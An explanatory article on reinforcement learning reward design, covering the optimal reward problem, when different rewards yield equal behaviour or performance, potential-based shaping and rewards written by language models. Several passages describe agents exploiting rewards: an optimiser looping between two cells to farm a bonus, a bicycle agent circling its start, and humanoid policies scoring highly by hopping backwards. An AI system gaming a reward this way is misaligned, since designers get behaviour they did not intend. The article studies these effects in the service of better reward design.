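# Which changes to an agent's reward leave its performance unchanged, and what this means for identifying a reward

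## Designer rewards, agent rewards and imperfect learners

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents which learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as they can. A designer writes a reward function, a rule that assigns a number, the reward, to each thing that can happen. Many different reward functions can produce the same behaviour. This gives the designer some freedom in choosing one, but it makes it harder to work out which reward an agent is pursuing by watching what it does. Both the freedom and the difficulty depend on the agent as well as on the reward.

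### States, actions and values

The standard model is the Markov decision process, which Sutton and Barto set out in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each time step, the agent picks an action in its current state, and the environment returns a reward and the next state. The transition probabilities T(s′|s, a) give the chance of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. They depend only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means.

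A row of three cells, s0, s1 and s2, illustrates most of what follows. The agent starts in s0 and can move left or right, and its moves never fail. Moving left from s0 leads to an exit and gives a reward of 0.2. Moving right from s2 leads to another exit and gives a reward of 1. Every other move gives a reward of 0. The exits are terminal states, so reaching one ends the episode, and the next episode begins at s0.

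What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of its future rewards with later ones counted for less:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and is 0.9 in the three-cell row. As Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, 1 − γ can be read as the probability that the process ends at the next step.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions: for each state, it gives the probability of each action. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onwards. The Q-value of a state and an action is the expected return if the agent takes that action first and follows the policy afterwards. An optimal policy has a value at least as high as every other policy's in every state. Every finite Markov decision process has one and some have several, but all the optimal policies share the same values, V*, and the same Q-values,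 Q*. These satisfy the Bellman optimality equation,

V*(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ T(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV*(s′)],

which equates the value of a state with the value of the best action there: the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the action leads.

In the row of cells, we can solve the equation from right to left. No return can exceed 1, since the agent receives a reward only once per episode, and moving right from s2 gives a reward of 1 immediately, so V*(s2) = 1. Neither move from s1 gives an immediate reward, and the best next state is s2, so V*(s1) = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. From s0 the agent can take a reward of 0.2 now or move to s1, and that move is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. So V*(s0) = 0.81, and the optimal policy moves right in every state.

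| State | Q* of moving left | Q* of moving right | V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| s1 | 0.729 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| s2 | 0.81 | 1 | 1 |

### Agents that fall short

Solving the Bellman equation exactly requires an accurate model of the environment and enough computation to use it. Sutton and Barto give the example of backgammon, where the rules are known but the computation is infeasible because the game has about 10²⁰ states. Practical agents are therefore bounded agents, meaning they cannot fully maximise their reward because their time, data, memory, model or planning depth is limited.

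The first learns Q-values from experience. A Q-learning agent keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), filled at the start with some initial values, often zero. After each move it shifts one entry part of the way towards what it has just seen:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)].

The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves. The agent also has to try actions that look bad, since its estimates may be wrong. Under the ε-greedy rule, it takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. Under the softmax (or Boltzmann) rule, it takes action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ), where the temperature τ sets how random the choice is.

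The ε-greedy rule depends only on the ranking of the estimates, while softmax depends on the size of the gap between them. Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* compares the two rules on pairs of estimates, with ε = 0.1 and τ = 1. For estimates of 4.9 and 5.1, ε-greedy picks the better action 95% of the time and softmax picks it 55% of the time. For estimates of 1 and 9, ε-greedy stays at 95% while softmax rises to nearly 100%. Even with estimates exactly equal to Q*, a softmax agent at temperature 1 would move right from s0 only about 65% of the time.

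Even in the small row of cells, a Q-learner can take a long time to learn. If α = 0.1, ε = 0.1, all initial values are zero and the agent first leaves by the left exit, Q(s0, left) rises to 0.02, and from then on the agent moves right from s0 only 5% of the time. A first straight run to the right exit raises Q(s2, right) to 0.1 but changes nothing at s0, because the updates carry value back only one cell per run. It takes seven such runs, with no further left exit in between, before Q(s0, right) exceeds 0.02. The learner does find the optimal values given unlimited experience, but a designer who counts the reward earned during learning may still consider its performance poor.

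The second kind of bounded agent has a model of the environment and looks ahead in it, but only so far. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, define this depth-limited planner by a recursion:

Q_d(s, a) = Σₛ′ T(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ maxₐ′ Q_{d−1}(s′, a′)], with Q₀ = 0.

The agent takes the action with the highest Q_d, plans again from the next state, and ignores everything more than d steps away. In the three-cell row, the reward of 1 is three moves from the start. A planner of depth 1 or 2 therefore values the left exit at 0.2 and going right at 0, so it always leaves by the left exit, however long it runs. A planner of depth 3 values going right at 0.81, so it goes right.

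### Two rewards instead of one

So far, the same reward has both measured how good the agent's behaviour is and driven that behaviour. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference between these roles with a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learner, Bob, who needs a signal to learn from. Reward can define the task, and it can also provide the "bread crumbs" that lead a learner towards solving it.

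The designer reward, by which the designer judges the agent's behaviour, can be a different function from the agent reward, which the agent learns from or plans with. Designer-measured performance is the expected total of designer reward over the agent's whole lifetime, so mistakes made during learning count. The two rewards may also accumulate differently. For example, Q-learning usually needs a discount to converge, but designers who use it often care about the undiscounted total.

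A designer reward does not exist for every goal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) proved that a reward and a discount (which may vary from step to step) can represent a designer's preferences over possible histories exactly when those preferences obey five axioms. Four are the classical axioms of expected utility, and the fifth governs how much a preference shrinks when the same step precedes both alternatives. When the axioms hold, the preferences determine the reward up to a positive scale factor. Determining the reward this way requires knowing the designer's preferences over all gambles between histories, so someone who only watches the agent act can determine much less about the reward.

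Here the designer knows the designer reward exactly and may still choose to give the agent a different one. Much of the writing on AI safety instead treats a gap between the two rewards as an accident. In the model of *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), for instance, the agent optimises a proxy because the designer's real preferences are too complex to specify exactly.

Sutton and Barto advise against this. In their example, a chess program should be rewarded for winning and not for taking pieces, or it may learn to take pieces and lose. They would instead put hints about how to win into the initial policy or the initial values. Sorg's doctoral thesis, *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011), uses nearly the same example to argue the opposite, that a reward for capturing the queen might help because wins are so rare a signal.

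Both hold in the three-cell row. If the depth-2 planner's reward has 0.5 added each time it enters s2, moving right from s0 scores 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which beats 0.2. The planner then walks to the right exit and earns 1 by the designer reward, up from 0.2. A perfect optimiser given the same modified reward never leaves, so it earns 0 by the designer reward. It can collect the 0.5 repeatedly by stepping back and forth between s1 and s2, for a discounted total of about 2.37 from s2, while the exit gives only 1.

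### The optimal reward problem

Whether the extra 0.5 is a good idea thus has no answer until someone names the agent. The optimal reward problem builds the agent into the question. In Sorg's formulation, with slightly simplified notation, it reads

R* = argmax_{R ∈ 𝓡} E[U_D(h) | h ~ M⟨G(R)⟩].

M is the environment. G is the agent, including its learning rule, planning depth and other limits, and G(R) is that agent running on the agent reward R. M⟨G(R)⟩ stands for this agent acting in M, and h is one resulting history, from the first observation to the last. U_D(h) is the designer return, which is the designer reward added up along h. The expectation E averages over chance in the environment and in the agent's choices. The search set 𝓡 contains the reward functions the designer is prepared to consider, and R* is a member of 𝓡 with the highest expected designer return.

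The idea began as a question about animals, and Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, put evolution in the designer's place. A fitness function scores whole life histories, and the optimal reward is the one that gives a particular learner the highest expected fitness over a range of environments. They tested this on a Q-learner in a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Each step on which the agent was not hungry added one to its fitness. Water added nothing, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Of 3,240 reward functions, many beat the best reward based on fitness alone, and all of those penalised thirst. The penalty also had to be about the right size, because some other rewards made not being thirsty so attractive that the agent avoided thirst but seldom ate.

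Sorg, Singh and Lewis then replaced evolution with a human designer and attributed the benefit to the agent's limits. Sorg's thesis put the problem in the form above, for a single environment. This loses no generality because a range of environments can be treated as one environment that begins by randomly selecting among them.

The thesis also has an experiment in which the best agent reward contradicts the designer's. The designer's reward is 0.04 for eating a worm and 1 for eating a fish. Worms are easy to find, but to get a fish the agent must carry a worm across the grid without eating it. Sorg searched for the best reward for a Q-learner at lifetimes from 1,000 to 50,000 steps. At lifetimes between roughly 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the agent has time to learn to fish but not to profit from it, and the best reward found punishes eating fish. From 26,000 steps on, it punishes eating worms,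 and the agent takes up fishing. With the designer's own reward, the agent switched to fishing only at lifetimes of about 40,000 steps, even though Sorg added whichever constant made that reward work best. These worlds are small and were built to make the effect visible, so they are evidence that a different reward can help, but not that it usually does.

In the optimal reward problem, if the search set includes the designer reward, an agent is guaranteed to do at least as well with R* as with the designer reward, by the designer's own measure. This follows because the maximum over a set is never below the score of any member. The guarantee holds for any agent and any environment, even when agent and designer add up their rewards differently. It does assume that the designer finds the true maximum, which Sorg's early experiments could only approximate, by brute-force search and repeated simulation.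 R* may also bring no improvement, since an agent that already maximises the designer return cannot do better.

More than one reward can attain the highest score in the formula. For example, the depth-2 planner in the three cells would also have walked to the right exit if the bonus for entering s2 had been 0.4 instead of 0.5. Which other rewards would work equally well for this agent, and could an observer who saw only its moves tell them apart?

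## Why the best agent reward is not unique

For the depth-2 planner in the three-cell row, an interval of bonuses works equally well. Let b be the bonus that the agent reward adds each time the planner enters s2. From s0, the planner compares 0.2 for leaving with 0.9b for moving right, so it moves right if b exceeds 2/9, or about 0.22. In s2, it compares 1 for leaving with 0.9b for stepping back and re-entering s2, so it leaves if b is below 10/9, or about 1.11. Every bonus between these limits produces the same three moves and a designer reward of 1 per episode.

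A perfect optimiser also has an interval of good bonuses, from about −0.68 to 0.211. When b is above this interval, the optimiser prefers collecting the bonus repeatedly to leaving. Neither this agent nor the depth-2 planner has a unique best bonus, and no bonus is best for both because their intervals do not overlap.

### Three kinds of equivalence

"Works equally well" can mean several things, and a definition from Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, keeps them apart. Take any function f that turns a reward into some other object, such as a policy or a number. Put two rewards R₁ and R₂ in the same cell if f(R₁) = f(R₂). The cells divide up the space of all rewards, and this division is the invariance partition of f. Three such functions matter here:

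- O(R) is the set of optimal policies under R in a given environment. Two rewards in the same cell of O are optimality-equivalent.
- B(R) is the behaviour of a given agent that runs on R, meaning the probability of each action after each history the agent can encounter. Two rewards in the same cell of B are behaviour-equivalent.
- J(R) is the designer-measured performance of that agent, E[U_D(h) | h ~ M⟨G(R)⟩]. Two rewards in the same cell of J are performance-equivalent.

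O depends on the environment and the discount factor, B depends on the agent as well, and J depends on all of these and on the designer reward.

Skalse and colleagues compare partitions by refinement. They write f ⪯ g if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂), which means that every cell of f lies inside a single cell of g. They use this relation to check whether a source of data, described by f, provides enough information for a use of the reward, described by g. For instance, an observer who sees only an agent's behaviour cannot distinguish between two rewards in the same cell of B.

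They also prove that if g(R) can be computed from f(R) alone, then f ⪯ g. The environment and the agent's behaviour together determine the probability of every history, and the designer return depends only on the history, so performance can be computed from behaviour. Therefore B ⪯ J, which means that behaviour-equivalent rewards are always performance-equivalent.

The reverse does not hold, and neither O nor B refines the other. A one-step planner in the three-cell row shows this. The planner compares only immediate rewards and breaks ties at random. The table gives the planner's results when the designer keeps the original designer reward, counts one episode as a lifetime and does not discount.

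| Agent reward | Optimal policy | One-step planner's path | Designer reward per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.2 at the left exit, 1 at the right exit | right in every cell | leaves by the left exit | 0.2 |
| Left exit changed to −0.1 | right in every cell | wanders between s0 and s1 until it reaches s2, then leaves by the right exit | 1 |
| Left exit changed to −0.1, and 0.01 added for moving right from s1 | right in every cell | walks straight to the right exit | 1 |
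| Right exit changed to 0.1 | left in every cell | leaves by the left exit | 0.2 |

Changing the left exit's reward from 0.2 to −0.1 leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because the right exit is worth 0.81 from s0 either way. The two rewards are therefore optimality-equivalent. They are not behaviour-equivalent, because the one-step planner cannot take the right exit into account from s0. It leaves by the left exit at once when the reward there is 0.2 and avoids that exit when the reward is −0.1.

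Changing the right exit's reward from 1 to 0.1 has the opposite effect. The trip from s0 to the right exit is now worth only 0.081, so the optimal policy switches to moving left in every cell, including s2. The one-step planner still chooses 0.2 over 0 in s0 and 0.1 over 0 in s2, so its choices stay the same in every cell. The two rewards are therefore behaviour-equivalent for this planner but not optimality-equivalent.

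The two rewards that give −0.1 at the left exit are performance-equivalent but not behaviour-equivalent. The planner takes three moves per episode with the 0.01 and five on average without it, but collects 1 in both cases. Performance equivalence depends on how the designer adds up reward. If the designer discounted by 0.9 per step, the planner would score 0.81 with the 0.01 and about 0.68 on average without it, so the rewards would no longer be performance-equivalent.

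If a perfect optimiser breaks ties based only on which actions are optimal, the set of optimal policies determines its behaviour. Then O ⪯ B ⪯ J, and any change to the reward that preserves the optimal policies leaves performance unchanged. For a bounded agent, O ⪯ B fails, because the agent may behave differently under two rewards that have the same optimal policies. Sorg concludes that many reward functions can express the same preferences, but the designer's choice among them may change what the agent does.

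### Derivation: a greedy learner has finitely many behaviours

The interval of good bonuses in the three-cell row is one example of a general pattern. The argument below is derived from the Q-learning update, not taken from a theorem in the literature.

In an environment with finitely many states and actions, a reward assigns a number to each of the n possible transitions, so it is a point in n-dimensional space. If a greedy or ε-greedy Q-learner runs for T steps with fixed initial values, learning rate, discount factor and ε, only finitely many histories can occur, because there are finitely many possible observations at each step.

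For any fixed history, each entry Q(s, a) in the agent's table is a continuous, piecewise linear function of the reward R, with finitely many pieces. The entries start as constants. Each update multiplies entries by constants, takes a maximum over actions, and adds a multiple of one of the n rewards, and these operations keep the entries continuous and piecewise linear with finitely many pieces.

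The reward affects the agent's choices only through the table, and the agent uses the table only to find the largest entry in its current state. Its choice therefore depends only on whether Q(s, a) is larger than, equal to or smaller than Q(s, b) for each pair of actions a and b. After a given history, both values are piecewise linear in the reward, so this comparison divides the space of rewards into finitely many regions with flat boundaries. Combining the divisions for every history and pair of actions still gives finitely many pieces. Within one piece, every comparison has the same result after every history, so the agent acts identically for all rewards in that piece. The random actions of an ε-greedy agent do not change this, because their probabilities do not depend on the reward.

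Designer-measured performance therefore takes only finitely many values, so a best reward always exists, even when the designer searches over all rewards. Most pieces are solid regions, inside which the designer can change all n numbers slightly at once without changing any of the agent's choices. If the best piece is solid, it contains a continuum of best rewards.

The same argument applies to depth-limited planners, because the recursion for Q_d also consists of sums, scalings and maxima. It holds whether the planner has the true model or estimates one by counting transitions, since the counts depend on the history and not on the reward. If the planner's model is fixed, the argument doesn't require a finite lifetime, because the planner makes the same finite set of comparisons forever.

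The argument does not establish how large the pieces are. Their number can grow enormously with the agent's lifetime, and the best one may be very small. A designer who tests only a coarse grid of rewards may find only one reward in the best piece, or none.

### Ties and softmax agents

On the boundary between two pieces, two estimates are equal and the agent chooses by its tie-breaking rule, so its behaviour there can differ from its behaviour on both sides. At b = 2/9, the depth-2 planner's estimates for the left exit and the walk to the right are equal, so it takes each half the time. It earns 0.6 per episode on average, compared with 0.2 just below b = 2/9 and 1 just above it.

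The best reward can also lie on a boundary. This happens when acting at random beats every fixed choice, for example because two places look the same to the agent but require opposite moves. The best rewards then form a set with fewer dimensions than usual, such as a line or a plane. This set is still a continuum unless it is a single point.

Softmax agents are a larger exception. Even a small change in the gap between two estimates slightly changes their behaviour, so the solid pieces disappear. Suppose a softmax Q-learner makes a transition and later returns to the state where that transition began, with at least two actions available there. Any change in the transition's reward will already have changed an entry in the agent's Q-table, and therefore its action probabilities in that state. Two rewards must agree on all such transitions to be behaviour-equivalent for this agent.

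A one-step planner in the three-cell row that uses softmax at temperature 1 earns about 0.41 of designer reward per episode when the agent's reward for the left exit is 0.2. If only that reward changes, to −0.1, the planner earns about 0.45, whereas the same change raised the greedy planner's earnings from 0.2 to 1. At −5, the softmax planner earns about 0.99. Its performance keeps rising as the reward for the left exit falls but never reaches 1, so no value of that reward is best unless the designer limits how large rewards can be in magnitude. With such a limit, performance has a maximum because it varies continuously, and a single reward may attain it.

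For softmax agents, more changes to the reward preserve performance than preserve behaviour. Raising one reward value may reduce performance by exactly as much as lowering another increases it, so many different reward functions can still produce the same intermediate level of performance. However, only one reward function may achieve the maximum.

### Choosing among tied rewards

Any reward with the highest score solves the optimal reward problem, and the problem gives no reason to prefer one solution over another. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) therefore refer to a set of optimal reward functions and note that it depends on the agent, the environment and the designer reward together.

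A designer who wants a single answer has to add a second criterion. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) does this for a designer who has a reward that measures success and an auxiliary reward that gives hints. An inner learning algorithm trains a policy on a blend of the two, and an outer search adjusts the blend so that the policy scores well on the reward that measures success. Gupta and colleagues point out that this search may have several optimal solutions, one of which ignores the hints.

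To choose among rewards that lead to equal performance, the outer search also adjusts the learner's discount factor and subtracts a penalty proportional to it. A learner with a small discount factor can do well only if the reward promptly indicates which actions are good, so the penalty favours blends that give quick and accurate feedback. Rewards that lead to equal performance for one learner can lead to very different performance for a more short-sighted one.

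### Why a search can stay on a sphere

A designer who knows in advance which rewards are behaviour-equivalent needs to test only one from each cell. Sorg and colleagues used this in their experiments with planners. Their rewards had the form R = β₁φ₁ + β₂φ₂ + …, where the φs are features of the situation and the βs are weights that the designer chooses. They searched only the weights on the unit sphere, where the squares of the weights sum to 1.

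This loses nothing for their agents. If the designer doubles every weight, every reward doubles. Since the recursion starts from Q₀ = 0, every planned value Q_d also doubles, and the action with the highest value stays the same. The same holds for any positive factor. All rewards along a ray from the origin therefore produce the same behaviour, and the sphere crosses each ray exactly once. The origin lies on no ray, so Singh, Lewis and colleagues tested it separately in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. All rewards there are zero, so all actions tie and the planner moves at random.

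One of their environments shows how much the direction of the weight vector matters. The agent searches for worms in a three-by-three grid of dead-end corridors and cannot sense a worm until it stands on the same square. The reward is a weighted sum of two features. The first indicates whether the agent has just eaten, and the second increases with the time since the agent last took the same action in the same place. With the designer's reward, which has weights (1, 0), the agent usually got stuck and ate about 1 worm on average over a lifetime of 10,000 steps. It ate about 61 with the zero reward and about 409 with the best weights the search found, (0.147, 0.989). By the scaling argument, weights of (1, 6.73) would have done exactly as well as those.

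The shortcut fails for a softmax planner, because scaling up the reward widens the gaps between values. It can also fail for a Q-learner whose initial values are not zero, because those values do not scale with the reward. Singh and colleagues had to account for this when they searched for the best reward based on fitness alone, which gives one number for having just eaten and a smaller number for everything else. All such rewards lead to the same policy for the planner in the worm environment, so one could represent them all. This was not true for a Q-learner in another environment, so they had to search over pairs of numbers.

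### Many good rewards in the Hungry–Thirsty world

Searches over large sets of rewards give some idea of how common good alternatives are. In Singh and colleagues' Hungry–Thirsty world, a grid with food in one corner and water in another, a reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Each of the 3,240 rewards in the search was used to train separate Q-learners for a lifetime of 75,000 steps, and was scored by their average fitness at the best of several settings of α and ε.

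The best reward gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being only hungry, 1.0 for being only thirsty and 0.5 for being neither. It therefore penalised thirst in a hungry agent by 0.04, the penalty at which performance peaked. The other good rewards had similar values for this important quantity.

Singh and colleagues also searched 54,000 rewards in a world where a Q-learner has to open boxes to find food. The boxes held food throughout the agent's lifetime in one version and only during the second half in the other. The best rewards that *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* lists for the two versions shared few numbers. When a box became half open, a hungry agent received 0.1 or 0.2 in the first version and −0.01 in the second, where most other situations gave it −0.05. Both rewards made opening a box more attractive to a hungry agent than anything except eating.

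These searches tested separate points on a grid and estimated each score from a limited number of simulated lives, so they cannot show that several rewards tie exactly for first place. The derivation above is better evidence for an exact tie. The searches do show that many rewards improve on the obvious choice, at least in worlds this small.

### A good reward for one learner can fail with another

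In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues returned to the Hungry–Thirsty world to test whether the same rewards are good for different learners. They let each of the reward's four numbers take one of nine values between −1 and 1, then dropped the rewards that plainly favoured drinking over eating, which left 5,196. With each reward, they trained ten Q-learners for 2,000 episodes of 200 steps and counted the steps on which the agent was not hungry, including those early in training. They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate and repeated the experiment.

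The ranking of the rewards hardly carried over from one discount factor or learning rate to another. Booth and colleagues compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.07 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.11 between learning rates of 0.25 and 0.05. One of the starkest cases was a reward that gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. In 1,000 further runs, its average score was between about 5,000 and 20,000 at a discount factor of 0.99 and between about 87,000 and 102,000 at 0.8.

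Booth and colleagues also compared a Q-learner with three learners that use neural networks. DDQN learns Q-values, while A2C and PPO adjust the policy directly. Training these takes longer, so the comparison used 107 rewards written by experts. In the easier layouts of food and water, all 107 had an optimal policy that does the task properly, so a perfect optimiser would have done equally well with any of them. The actual learners did better with some rewards than with others, and the rank correlations between algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. One reward led to a score of about 232,000 with DDQN and 107 with A2C, and the difference remained significant when they repeated the test with 30 more runs.

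Correlations this low probably overstate the disagreement. If many rewards are nearly performance-equivalent for a learner, their order in an average of ten runs is due to chance, and two rankings will look unrelated even if both learners agree on which rewards perform very badly. The repeated tests avoid this problem, and in 16 of 18 comparisons over 1,000 runs each, the best reward for one setting did statistically significantly better than rewards from the top three for another setting. In one case, two learners, PPO and A2C, had the same best reward out of the 107, which was 1 for not being hungry and 0 otherwise.

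The effect also appeared when people designed the rewards. Booth and colleagues asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the Hungry–Thirsty task. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easier layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. With DDQN, one participant's discarded reward scores about 138,000 and the submitted one about 1,000. All this evidence comes from one small world, but its rewards have only four numbers, which leaves little room to tailor them to an algorithm.

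### Rewards that language models write

Recent methods use a language model to propose candidate rewards for the optimal reward problem. The best-known is Eureka, which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023. The language model receives a description of the task and the environment's source code, and it writes a batch of reward functions as short programs. Eureka trains a policy on each, keeps the reward whose policy does best at the task, and shows the model how the values of that reward's parts changed during training so that it can write a better batch.

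*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) puts Eureka and 13 other methods into a common framework and compares several of them on simulated robots. In one round of Eureka on a task where a robot arm presses a button, all eight rewards were working programs meant to describe the same task, but the success rates of the resulting policies ranged from 0% to 89%.

The same study measured how close the winning rewards came to the reference reward, which people wrote for the benchmark and the language model does not see. It used a distance called EPIC, which removes certain additions to a reward that never change the optimal policies, then compares what is left by correlation over a sample of transitions. Two rewards at distance 0 have the same optimal policies, and unrelated rewards are about 0.7 apart.

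On ten robot-arm tasks, the rewards from Eureka and two later methods were about 0.2 from the reference reward, and those from a fourth method about 0.3. Over five rounds of search, the distance shrank significantly in only one of 40 combinations of method and task and grew significantly in ten. Distance was also almost uncorrelated with success. Its rank correlation with the benchmark score was −0.08 on the robot-arm tasks and +0.08 on four movement tasks, although it reached 0.4 in either direction on single tasks.

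So the search finds rewards that train good policies without recovering the reward that a person wrote. This does not mean that any reward would work, because all four methods stayed far closer to the reference than random rewards did, and the lack of correlation holds only within that range. On the robot-arm tasks, the benchmark score measures success by counting completed tasks. The reference reward is another agent reward, which people designed to make learning easier, so there is no reason why the best reward for a particular learner should resemble it.

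How much the choice of reward matters again depends on the learner. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* trained its robot arms with a modest version of PPO because a stronger learner solves several of the tasks under almost any reasonable reward. With a strong learner, many of the candidate rewards would have been close to performance-equivalent, and the experiment could not have distinguished them.

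The study also contains a less welcome case of performance-equivalence. On two tasks in which a simulated humanoid has to walk or crawl, nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, but human raters judged the movements of all nine unnatural. Two hand-scripted policies earned a similar amount by hopping while facing backwards or by rocking in place. If the reference reward is the designer reward, a reward that trains an agent to walk can be performance-equivalent to one that trains it to hop while facing backwards. A designer who cares about the difference has to include it in the designer reward.

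## Changes to a reward that keep every optimal policy

A perfect optimiser performs equally well under any two optimality-equivalent rewards, at least if it breaks ties the same way under both. Some changes to a reward produce an optimality-equivalent reward in every environment, while others produce one only in tasks that never end, or only while the transition probabilities stay fixed.

### Scaling a reward and adding a constant

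Multiplying every reward by the same positive number c multiplies every policy's expected return by c. The ranking of policies doesn't change, so the optimal policies stay the same in every environment. The factor has to be positive because zero makes all policies equally good and a negative factor reverses their ranking.

An affine rescaling also adds a constant, so that R becomes cR + k. In a task that never ends, the agent receives the extra k at every step whatever it does. Every return then changes by

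k + γk + γ²k + … = k/(1 − γ),

which is the same for all policies, so the optimal policies again stay the same.

This argument fails when the agent's actions affect the number of steps. The table gives the returns from s0 in the three-cell row, with a discount factor of 0.9, for the two direct routes out and for never leaving.

| Constant added to each step | Left exit | Right exit | Never leaving |
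|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.81 | 0 |
| +1 | 1.2 | 3.52 | 10 |
| −1 | −0.8 | −1.9 | −10 |

Adding +1 to the reward at every step makes a perfect optimiser move between the cells forever. Adding −1 makes it take the nearest exit, even though the reward there is smaller. The optimal policy in this row of cells stays the same for any added constant between about −0.36 and 0.11. If every episode had the same fixed length, adding any constant would leave the optimal policy unchanged.

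### Potential-based shaping

Rewarding an agent for progress can go wrong in a similar way. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point. The perfect optimiser in the three-cell row did much the same when it received 0.5 for each entry into s2.

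Potential-based shaping prevents this. The designer chooses a function Φ of the state, called the potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. Suppose Φ is 0.556 in s2 and 0 everywhere else. Entering s2 still adds 0.9 × 0.556 = 0.5 to the reward, but leaving s2 in either direction now subtracts 0.556. The subtraction comes one step later, so it is discounted to 0.5 at the time of entry, and a trip into s2 and back gains nothing. The perfect optimiser therefore leaves by the right exit, and so does the depth-2 planner, which still counts the 0.5 when planning from s0. This shaping is best for both agents, which was not true of any simple bonus for entering s2.

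Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that shaping of this form never changes the optimal policies, whatever the potential and whatever the environment. The proof adds up the extra rewards along a path through states x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on:

[γΦ(x₁) − Φ(x₀)] + γ[γΦ(x₂) − Φ(x₁)] + γ²[γΦ(x₃) − Φ(x₂)] + …

The term γΦ(x₁) in the first bracket cancels −γΦ(x₁) in the second, γ²Φ(x₂) in the second cancels −γ²Φ(x₂) in the third, and so on. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(x_T) − Φ(x₀) remains. The term γᵀΦ(x_T) shrinks to zero as T grows if the task never ends, γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. The extra rewards then add up to −Φ(x₀), which depends only on where the path begins.

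Now take the optimal Q-value of an action a in a state s. Every path that it averages over begins in s, so shaping lowers the return of each path by Φ(s). Writing Q*′ for the optimal Q-values under the shaped reward, this gives

Q*′(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − Φ(s).

Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. Klassen notes that shaping also lowers the Q-values of any fixed policy by this amount. Each policy therefore falls short of the optimum by the same amount as before, so a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal.

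Choosing the potential Φ = V* makes the optimal value of every state zero. In the three-cell row, moving right then earns 0 in every cell, and moving left earns −0.61 in s0, −0.171 in s1 and −0.19 in s2. Each of these negative rewards is the Q*-value of moving left minus that of moving right, so the immediate reward for a mistake includes the full loss in return. A designer who knew V* would have little need for a learner, but a rough estimate of V* is a natural candidate for Φ.

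Potentials in physics work similarly. A hiker who returns to the starting point has gained no height, whatever the route. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) develops this comparison formally and treats shaping as a gradient. The idea is older than its use in reinforcement learning, and the course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with an earlier version from 1975.

### No other addition is safe in every environment

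Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. If an added reward F(s, a, s′) cannot be written as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for any potential Φ, then there are transition probabilities and an original reward R for which no policy that is optimal under R + F is optimal under R.

Suppose F differs between two actions that take the agent from s to the same s′, in an environment where both actions always lead there. If R is higher for the action with the lower F, by half the difference in F, then adding F to R makes the other action better.

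Otherwise F depends only on s and s′. Let z be any state, and let −Φ(s) be the total extra reward for going straight from s to z and staying there. A detour from s through s′ to z then brings a total of F(s, s′) − γΦ(s′). If the detour and the direct route always brought the same total, F(s, s′) would equal γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), making F potential-based. Since F is not potential-based, the totals must differ for some s and s′. Suppose these are the only two routes from s, and the route with the lower total is better under R by half the difference. Then that route is optimal under R, but the other is optimal under R + F.

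The converse concerns additions that must be safe for all transition probabilities and all original rewards. The course notes *Inverse RL* point out that more additions may be safe once both are fixed. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns against the common reading that all useful shaping must be potential-based. In the three-cell row, a bonus for entering s2 is not potential-based, but any such bonus between −0.68 and 0.211 leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The designer has to solve the task first to know this, which isn't necessary for a potential-based addition.

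### Potentials where an episode ends

In an episode of N steps, the extra rewards telescope to γᴺΦ(x_N) − Φ(x₀). The first term vanishes only if the task goes on forever; otherwise it depends on the final state x_N, and so on what the agent did.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two terminal states, each one step from the start. Entering the first earns 0 and entering the second earns 100, so the agent should choose the second. If the first has a potential of 1,000 and the second a potential of 10, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, each minus the starting state's potential. For any discount factor γ above 10/99, or about 0.1, the agent prefers the first.

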